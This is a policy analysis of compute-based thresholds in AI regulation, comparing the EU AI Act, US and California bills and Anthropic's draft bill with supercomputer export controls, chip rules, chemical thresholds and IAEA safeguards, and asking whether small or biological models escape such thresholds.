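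LawAI recommends that laws with compute thresholds include a purpose clause, periodic reviews and a body responsible for updates that has the information and expertise to make them. The purpose clause matters because without it, reviewers can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the purpose is to catch models with a known dangerous ability, better methods are a reason to lower it, but if the purpose is to catch the newest models, growing training runs are a reason to raise it.

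The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from a regulator that wants more power. But if cheaper models gained a dangerous ability, the government could not lower the thresholds to cover them without going back to Congress. That might take longer than the two years or so in which the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold.

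California has not specified whether its threshold should rise or fall. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by January 1, 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments and accepted standards. Anthropic's framework similarly proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than a compute threshold, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

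A review can end with a report that nobody acts on. Legislators face more pressure if the threshold has a sunset date and expires unless they renew it, but if they cannot agree, the protection disappears. A safer law would name a fallback. For example, if nobody had completed a review within two years, the threshold could change automatically by a formula in the statute, so both sides would know beforehand what would happen if they stalled.

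Kumar and Manning suggest that governments facing too many models could either cover fewer of them or require less of the less risky ones and hire more staff. The second option fits the evidence better because it uses fixed and moving thresholds for the purposes each suits. Every model above a low, fixed compute threshold would take a short set of tests for known dangerous abilities. Only models near the frontier would also get a long, open-ended investigation. Under the middle forecasts for 2028, about 48 new models would take the short tests and about 15 would get full investigations. The capability threshold that triggers restrictions would stay the same for all models, however old or small, until someone could show that defenses had improved enough to relax it.

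Even this scheme would need somebody to lower the compute threshold whenever testers found a dangerous ability in a model close to it. The regulator would also have to test some models below the threshold, because otherwise it would not find out that the threshold is too high.

### The EU's unfinished review

The European Union already has an awkward hybrid. The AI Act uses a fixed threshold to identify the most advanced models, a group that changes as the frontier moves. Developers can contest a classification and the Commission can designate smaller models, but both corrections work one model at a time. That was manageable with four models but would be slow with 165.

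The EU can also raise or lower the threshold itself, usually through a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend a secondary part of a law without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In the note, the Act's other criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. That order seems wrong if compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, because those criteria could help the Commission decide which smaller models to designate.

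Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 in the coming months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market and how adaptability fits with legal predictability. Predictability matters because a company that plans a training run a year ahead wants to know what rules will apply when the run finishes.

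The Commission's original reason for the threshold now supports raising it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the Commission said the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP were "not yet well enough understood". That was reasonable when few such models existed, but it is harder to maintain now that developers have built dozens.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude about half of the models that Kumar and Manning expect to be above 10^25 at the end of 2028. But the developers of those models would no longer have to test them for systemic risks, so the Commission would lose much of the evidence it needs to decide which ones to designate. If legislators were willing, they could avoid this by setting lighter duties for models between 10^25 and 10^26.

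### David Sacks and the dispute over 10^25

American politicians are having the same argument about Anthropic's draft bill, which sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. On October 17, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether that was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

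David Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his complaint that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP behind the leading models. He argued that rules meant for advanced systems would therefore impose costs on smaller firms, which are less able to absorb them than rich laboratories.

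The most direct reply is that Anthropic's framework covers a developer that meets the compute threshold only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Newcomer's *David Sacks warning about Anthropic*, written before the draft bill leaked, remarked that companies of this size are not exactly "mom-and-pop". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a broader version of this defense in August, saying that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

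Startup investors have asked for something similar. *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), favors a condition based on revenue. The firm has an obvious interest in sparing the companies it funds from the requirements.

This reply holds only if the bill keeps the company-size condition. With the compute threshold alone, the bill would deserve Sacks's criticism, because a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $10 million at 2024 prices, which many startups could raise. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company would like to see in law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

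A second reply concerns the threshold's purpose. Anthropic's framework bases its thresholds on the company's understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. Sacks assumes that the threshold should follow the largest models when he asks whether 10^25 is still the frontier. If Anthropic's understanding is right, the threshold's distance from the frontier doesn't matter. At threefold efficiency gains a year, 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as about 5 × 10^26 with the methods of early 2023, more than 20 times the compute estimated for GPT-4.

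That comparison shows that a model of this size could be quite capable, but it doesn't show that the model would be dangerous, and the framework gives no calculation for its figure. In September 2025, Anthropic called California's threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Nine months later it proposed a threshold ten times lower. Better methods could explain only part of that change, since a threefold improvement each year would account for a factor of about 2.3. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing test results for models near 10^25 FLOP.

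Sacks's argument is stronger when he says "eventually". Anthropic would adjust its $500 million revenue condition only for inflation, and AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. Within a few years, the law might cover dozens of companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier. These companies would be large enough to pay for the required testing, so the damage to startups would be smaller than he suggests. But an agency reviewing the criteria each year would have to decide whether to keep examining all of them, and it should base that decision on what the tests had found.

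## How have numerical thresholds worked in export control and hazardous materials law?

Between 1991 and 2002, the United States repeatedly raised the speed at which a computer counted as a controlled supercomputer, from 195 to 190,000 million operations per second, almost a thousandfold increase. Chemical and nuclear regulators also use numerical thresholds but have less reason to change them, because the hazard from a given quantity of a material, such as a tonne of chlorine, stays the same over time.

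### Supercomputer exports

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted computer exports to make it harder for the Soviet Union to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 the two countries replaced their list of machines with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures a computer's speed, unlike training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model.

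In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no license, while countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. For the third tier, which included Russia, China and India, the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases. The table shows the main steps, using the third tier's civilian threshold from 1996 until the distinction between military and civilian buyers ended in 2000.

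| Year | Threshold | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | By 1993, some graphics workstations were faster |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Researchers expected widely sold computers to reach 7,500 within about a year |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Linked groups of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | President Clinton said he favored ending the controls |
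| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Officials expected servers this fast to be common within months |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new formula replaced MTOPS |

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to judge whether a buyer was civilian. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that the government issued 395 computer export licenses in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

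### The range in which a threshold is useful

To give the choice of number a firmer basis, Goodman and colleagues proposed that a useful threshold lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the computer speed that rivals can obtain regardless of export controls, either by building their own computers or by buying models sold too widely to track. The upper bound is the lowest speed that a dangerous application needs, excluding applications that rivals can already run. A threshold below the lower bound burdens manufacturers without stopping anyone, while one above the upper bound lets rivals buy a computer that they need for a dangerous application and could not otherwise get.

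To estimate the upper bound, the researchers asked military engineers for the smallest computer that would do each job. One group of weapons research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. The researchers put the lower bound in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000, so a threshold of 6,000 would have fallen between the two bounds.

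But the range was narrowing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put both groups of tasks within rivals' reach. Better algorithms were also reducing the computing power each task required, and some important tasks had never needed much. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

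Once rivals can run every dangerous application on computers that nobody can control, no useful threshold exists. New applications can make a threshold useful again if they need much faster machines. The rule's best feature is that it can show when a control is no longer worthwhile, as well as where to set it.

The estimates behind the rule were weak. GAO complained that the study had no empirical evidence that computers at these speeds were uncontrollable. For example, the study suggested that a model became hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units sold. The study also examined what the American military did with fast computers, not what Russia or China could do with them, because the US government had not collected enough information. Officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000, well below the speed that the study considered controllable.

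### When ordinary computers caught up

By 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and a new co-author, Patrick Homer, considered the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they found it increasingly hard to name an application that was extremely important, likely to interest a rival, and impossible without a computer that governments could control.

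The threshold also applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could link unrestricted computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the threshold was 28,000. A research center in India had also built a cluster. GAO called the controls ineffective, although scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that a cluster is harder to run than to build.

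After rivals' computers caught up with the old threshold, the government kept raising it but largely stopped estimating the upper bound. A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase by examining foreign availability, every potential military use at the new speed, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the president's reports in 2000 covered only some military uses and didn't explain how those uses would affect security. The government was raising the threshold to keep up with the market, with little regard for what buyers could do with the computers.

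The government then raised the threshold ahead of the market, to 190,000 MTOPS. It justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the government had named was making such a server. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had done no formal study of their own. A Defense Department analysis had also concluded that clusters did not offer the same capabilities as a single high-performance computer, so the earlier figure of 70,000 MTOPS probably overstated what rivals could do.

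Companies that sell a product have an interest in saying that it will soon be widely available. The same problem could arise with AI if regulators raised a threshold because developers predicted that competitors would soon release equally capable models.

Even so, the older thresholds eventually covered ordinary computers. By 2004 new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed an export license for Russia or China under the 1996 rules.

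### Changing the measure

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the scientific power of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which are useful for video but less useful for weapons research.

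The new formula counts only operations on high-precision numbers. It multiplies each processor's top speed by 0.9 if the processor is specially designed to work on whole rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds the results. The total is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

But the formula leaves a large gap, as two examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors of the time, each rated 0.00156, scored 1.6, more than twice the threshold of 0.75. The same number of processors in 256 small servers connected by Ethernet, a standard office network, scored 0.00624, the same as a single server and 1/120 of the threshold.

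Officials did this deliberately because they knew that Chinese clusters were already among the world's fastest computers, and they wanted to control the specialized machines that they still could. This is a sensible way to apply the lower bound, but it makes a cluster's score almost no guide to what its owner can do with it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to address all three of the law's requirements.

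### Chips built to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license if it crossed both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

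Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It performed 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a processing score of 4,992, and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the processing speed but cut the interconnect to 400, and later modified its faster H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Intel also sold a scaled-down Gaudi 2 chip, according to Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*. Slower interconnect makes it harder to train a large model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

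A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses too. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the bureau had tried to avoid unduly interfering with trade, which may be why the original rule was so narrow. The revision also added a threshold for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Without it, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips, each below the processing threshold, for the buyer to combine.

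Nvidia then made the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which chips of its density needed a license. The score was about 15% of the H100's, but the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H20 was 20% faster at inference, or running a trained model. Inference speed often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and the rule had no threshold for memory speed.

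In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, but it began granting licenses that summer. In January 2026 the bureau further loosened its policy for China. It had presumed that it would refuse licenses for more powerful chips, but now agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States. The change covered Nvidia's H200, whose processing score is almost seven times the H20's. The 2023 thresholds still determined which chips needed a license.

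The government had also tried to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, under the departing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required licenses to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. This applied Goodman and colleagues' lower bound to AI models, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

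### Threshold quantities for chlorine

Rules for plants that make or use dangerous chemicals set thresholds by weight. Two American rules and the European Union's Seveso III Directive, for example, set thresholds for chlorine, a poisonous gas that water utilities use as a disinfectant and that can drift into nearby neighborhoods.

| Rule | Chlorine threshold | Main duties at or above it |
|---|---|---|
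| OSHA's process safety rule | 1,500 pounds (0.68 tonnes) | Analyze hazards, maintain equipment and train workers |
| EPA's risk management rule | More than 2,500 pounds (1.13 tonnes) | Estimate the worst release that could reach the public and file a plan |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | Notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | Also submit a safety report, prepare emergency plans and inform the public |

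These rules increase a site owner's duties as the possible accident gets larger, but none of them limits how much chlorine the site may keep. The highest threshold is 37 times the lowest for the same gas, so good scientific data on a hazard does not settle where a threshold should go. The rules also have different purposes. OSHA protects workers near the tank, while EPA protects people outside the site.

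Chlorine often comes in one-ton (2,000-pound) containers. A water plant with one container is above OSHA's threshold but below EPA's. A plant with two connected containers is above both, because the rules treat connected containers as one process. The rules also treat separate containers this way if they are close enough for one accident to involve them all, so a plant can't avoid the rules just by using smaller tanks. It can avoid them by keeping less chlorine on site, which also reduces the amount that could leak.

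Storing less chlorine to get below a threshold usually makes a site safer, although extra deliveries may move some of the risk onto the roads. This is an important difference from the chip rules. Nvidia got below a chip threshold by weakening the feature that the rule measured, but the chip was still very good at other things.

Seveso III also adds different substances together. For each one, the owner divides the quantity on site, *q*, by that substance's threshold, *Q*. The site is covered if the fractions add up to at least one:

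*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. The lower-tier thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes, so neither chemical crosses its own, but the lower-tier duties still apply because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The upper-tier thresholds are 25 and 200 tonnes, which give a sum of about 0.37, so the upper-tier duties do not apply. The directive requires separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as explosions, and environmental hazards, so the fractions for a poison and an explosive are added only if the two share a type of hazard.

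### What the lists missed

Thresholds set for listed chemicals don't cover chemicals that aren't on the list. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, published a study of 167 serious incidents since 1980 in which chemicals had reacted uncontrollably, killing 108 people in total. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA rules did not cover.

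OSHA chose the reactive chemicals on its list by their instability ratings. But reactions also depend on temperature, contamination and what else is in the tank, and two fairly stable chemicals can be dangerous together. About 60% of the incidents involved chemicals that were unrated or rated as no special hazard. The board recommended covering dangerous reactions more broadly instead of relying on a list of individual chemicals.

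On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's process safety list nor EPA's risk management list. The company had filed a plan with EPA, but only for its ammonia, which did not explode. The Department of Homeland Security had a separate program against theft and sabotage, and the company held far more ammonium nitrate than that program's threshold. But the program relied on companies to report their own holdings, and this company had not reported its ammonium nitrate.

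Seveso III lists ammonium nitrate, but it probably wouldn't have covered the West site either. The site held 40 to 60 tons, and the lower-tier threshold is 1,250 tonnes for fertilizer that passes a test of resistance to detonation. For material that fails the test or does not meet specifications, the threshold is 10 tonnes. So coverage would have depended more on the fertilizer's condition than on its weight. Listing a substance is therefore not enough if its threshold is set on the assumption that people will store it properly.

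### Plutonium and detection time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses during manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

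The IAEA's wording is close to OpenAI's "cannot rule out", but the IAEA's doubt has a physical basis. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Critics argue that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less, and that the IAEA should therefore lower its figure.

The IAEA also bases its goals for detecting a diversion on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. But a country might convert plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal could still detect the diversion too late.

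### What AI regulators can borrow

The IAEA's idea of tying inspection frequency to conversion time suits AI well. If a developer could add a dangerous capability to a model with a few weeks of further training, testing it every six months is too slow, even if the threshold is well chosen. Tiers also transfer easily to AI. Most models could get short tests and those near the frontier full investigations, much like Seveso III's two tiers.

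Seveso's rule for adding up quantities is harder to copy for AI. It works for chemicals because 6 tonnes of chlorine is a meaningful share of a dangerous amount. Two models each trained with half the threshold amount of compute are not necessarily as dangerous as one trained with all of it, and together may be no more dangerous than either alone. Adding up compute makes sense for the successive stages of training one model, or for stopping a developer from splitting a training run on paper. Judging what several models can do together requires testing them together, just as the Chemical Safety Board wanted companies to consider chemicals in the combinations they actually use.

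Goodman and colleagues' lower bound matters for rules that restrict models, because holding back a model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally capable one. It matters less for a duty to test, because the results can still warn hospitals or power companies about what attackers can do. Applying the rule to AI would require estimating both what attackers can already get and what they need. The supercomputer controls suggest that officials will be tempted to neglect the second estimate because it is harder to make.

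The metric itself may also need replacing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to revise or replace a metric as well as change the threshold value. Replacing one can take a long time. Goodman and colleagues already doubted MTOPS in 1995, and the government kept it for another 11 years.

The main obstacle to borrowing from chemical law is that better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve, whereas the toxicity of a kilogram of chlorine is fixed. Chlorine regulators can therefore concentrate on whether anyone has exceeded the threshold, but AI regulators also have to watch the models just below it.

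## Do size-based thresholds miss dangerous small and specialized models?

A compute threshold misses dangerous models that were trained with less compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled.

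Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. A lower threshold would address the first complaint by covering more small models, but would worsen the second by putting more harmless models under strict standards. A higher threshold would do the reverse.

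Newsom asked for rules based on evidence, but he did not name a dangerous small model. SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047. It burdens the developer of a harmless model above the threshold much less than SB 1047 would have, but it misses small models in the same way.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) had set out a fuller version of the objection that July. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to keep up, because developers increasingly improve models by other means, such as better data. Some dangerous models would then fall below the threshold and escape an audit. As part of her evidence, she cited a public leaderboard of language models, where the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39%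 to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

But a model with few parameters has not necessarily used little compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. The comparison still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute did better. But both models were well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison doesn't show that a model below the threshold can match one above it.

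### How general-purpose models gain ability below the threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided better evidence with V3, a model it released with open weights in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is a third of the EU threshold and about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. V3 still outscored the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

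In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, four months after o1 first appeared. This shows that a model below the threshold can catch up quickly in some skills, though these tests don't measure danger.

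In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined several ways developers could make models more capable with little training compute, or with compute that the law might not count. One way is to train an existing model further. The EU counts this additional compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the 2023 US executive order did. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could apparently have trained a model to just under that figure, then continued training it on new data without coming under the bill.

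Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting further training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so cutting it by 2%, the smallest change they consider statistically reliable, takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). The rule would spare people who make small adjustments to existing models, such as the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama on Hugging Face. But a 2% fall in average error doesn't reliably show how much any particular skill has improved. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that further training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute has sometimes improved a model's performance drastically.

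Counting the compute used for further training also helps only with models already close to the threshold. Even if DeepSeek had used as much compute to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3, the total would still have been below 10^25 FLOP.

Distilling a large "teacher" model into a small "student" can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The tenfold figure probably overstates the saving, because a student a tenth the size of its teacher may be less capable. They also cite an experiment in which the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a 2.5-fold saving.

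A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos would close this loophole by regulating every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This rule is simple, but it would also cover many harmless students, such as a small model trained to summarize emails.

Developers and users can also use more compute when they run a model, for instance by letting it reason longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where they continue longer.

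The expense of using extra computation to answer a question limits how far companies can use it to avoid regulation. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with a thousand times the computation costs $10, which is too much for a popular chatbot. But $10 is cheap for an attacker who needs only a few good answers and can check whether they work. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to apply when the user decides how long the model runs. It would be more practical for testers to give a model as much computation as a plausible attacker could afford.

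Model expansion saves the least compute. A developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. The 76% came from an experiment on a small image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. Even a 76% saving would only let a developer use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that would otherwise need about 4 × 10^25. Nobody has shown that savings this large are possible at that scale.

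### Biological models

Specialized biological models fit Newsom's description more closely. Some learn from protein or DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use them to predict what a protein does or to design a new one. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some large language models. Among models whose training compute is known, it ranged from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biological training runs used about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading language models.

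The table compares two large biological models with the language models above and with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The other figures are estimates based on the number of parameters in use and the amount of training data.

| Model | Type of data | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
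|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Language | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Language | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Language | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading protein language models grows about 3.7-fold a year, although the true rate could be anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold. At 3.7-fold, the largest would go from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about 21 months. More specialized models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, use about a tenth as much compute, and their compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, they would take almost six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

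But size is a poor guide to what these models can do. Epoch AI concludes that the amount and quality of data limit their progress more than compute does. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* likewise describes the benefits of scale for biological models as modest or inconsistent. A developer with unusually good data could therefore train a much more capable model without using more compute.

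There is little evidence about how much risk these models add. Only 3% of the models in Epoch AI's database came with a risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities, and most of those were leading language models. Of the other models, only 1.4% had documented safeguards. Most biological models may not need them, since nearly half of the database is tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules such as drugs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* judges that Evo 2 itself most likely poses a low misuse risk, partly because other public biological models already outperform it. But it warns that general-purpose AI agents are making the safeguards on such models easier to defeat.

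Newsom's warning about specialized models is plausible but unproven. Compute thresholds miss nearly all of these models, and developers have tested too few of them to show whether this matters. A biological design tool probably adds less danger on its own than a chatbot that can guide a novice, because the tool's user still needs to know what to ask for and how to make it. That need for expertise shrinks as chatbots get better at operating these tools for people.

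### How well do the replies work?

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, so a large model would face strict standards only if tests showed dangerous abilities. This would address Newsom's complaint about basic functions but not his complaint about small models, because the rule wouldn't require anyone to test Evo 2 if the filter didn't select it.

Supporters also reply that the largest models give early warning, that governments can set lower thresholds for particular kinds of data, and that regulators can designate dangerous models individually. The table shows how well each reply addresses the different ways models can gain ability while staying below the threshold.

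| Source of the ability | Early warning from the largest models | Lower threshold for particular data | Individual designation by the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological data | Weak | Useful, but compute is a poor measure | Probably unavailable for models that work only with biological sequences |
| Distillation | Good, because the teacher comes first | Little help | Possible |
| More computation at the time of use | Fair, if testers also use a lot of computation | Little help | Possible, if tests reveal the ability |
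| Reinforcement learning and other later training | Uneven | Little help | Possible |
| Model expansion | Good, because the savings are small | Little help | Possible, but rarely needed |

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that compute thresholds give early warning. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Early warning works well for distillation, because testers who find that a teacher model can write working cyberattacks know to look for the same ability in its students.

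Using large models as an early warning about smaller ones works less well for new training methods. OpenAI released the small o1-mini in the same month as o1, so the larger model gave the public no warning about the smaller one. This approach hardly works at all for biological models, because tests of a chatbot reveal little about a model trained on DNA.

Early warning also helps only if regulators act on it. Developers of smaller models that later acquire a known dangerous ability have no extra duties unless regulators lower the threshold or designate those models.

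#### A lower threshold for biology

The 2023 executive order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of its general threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites the lower threshold as an example of rules aimed at biological risk. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded that threshold sixfold, and Hooker reported that many other biological models were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were clearly riskier than earlier ones, and suggested that the threshold might be too low.

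The order required only reporting, so a few false positives would have done little harm. The word "mainly" was a bigger weakness. Hooker pointed out that a developer could keep biological data below half of the total, and the general threshold of 10^26 would then apply instead. Some models, such as the scientific language model Galactica-120B, had already acquired biological abilities from mixed data, though their developers weren't trying to avoid the rule.

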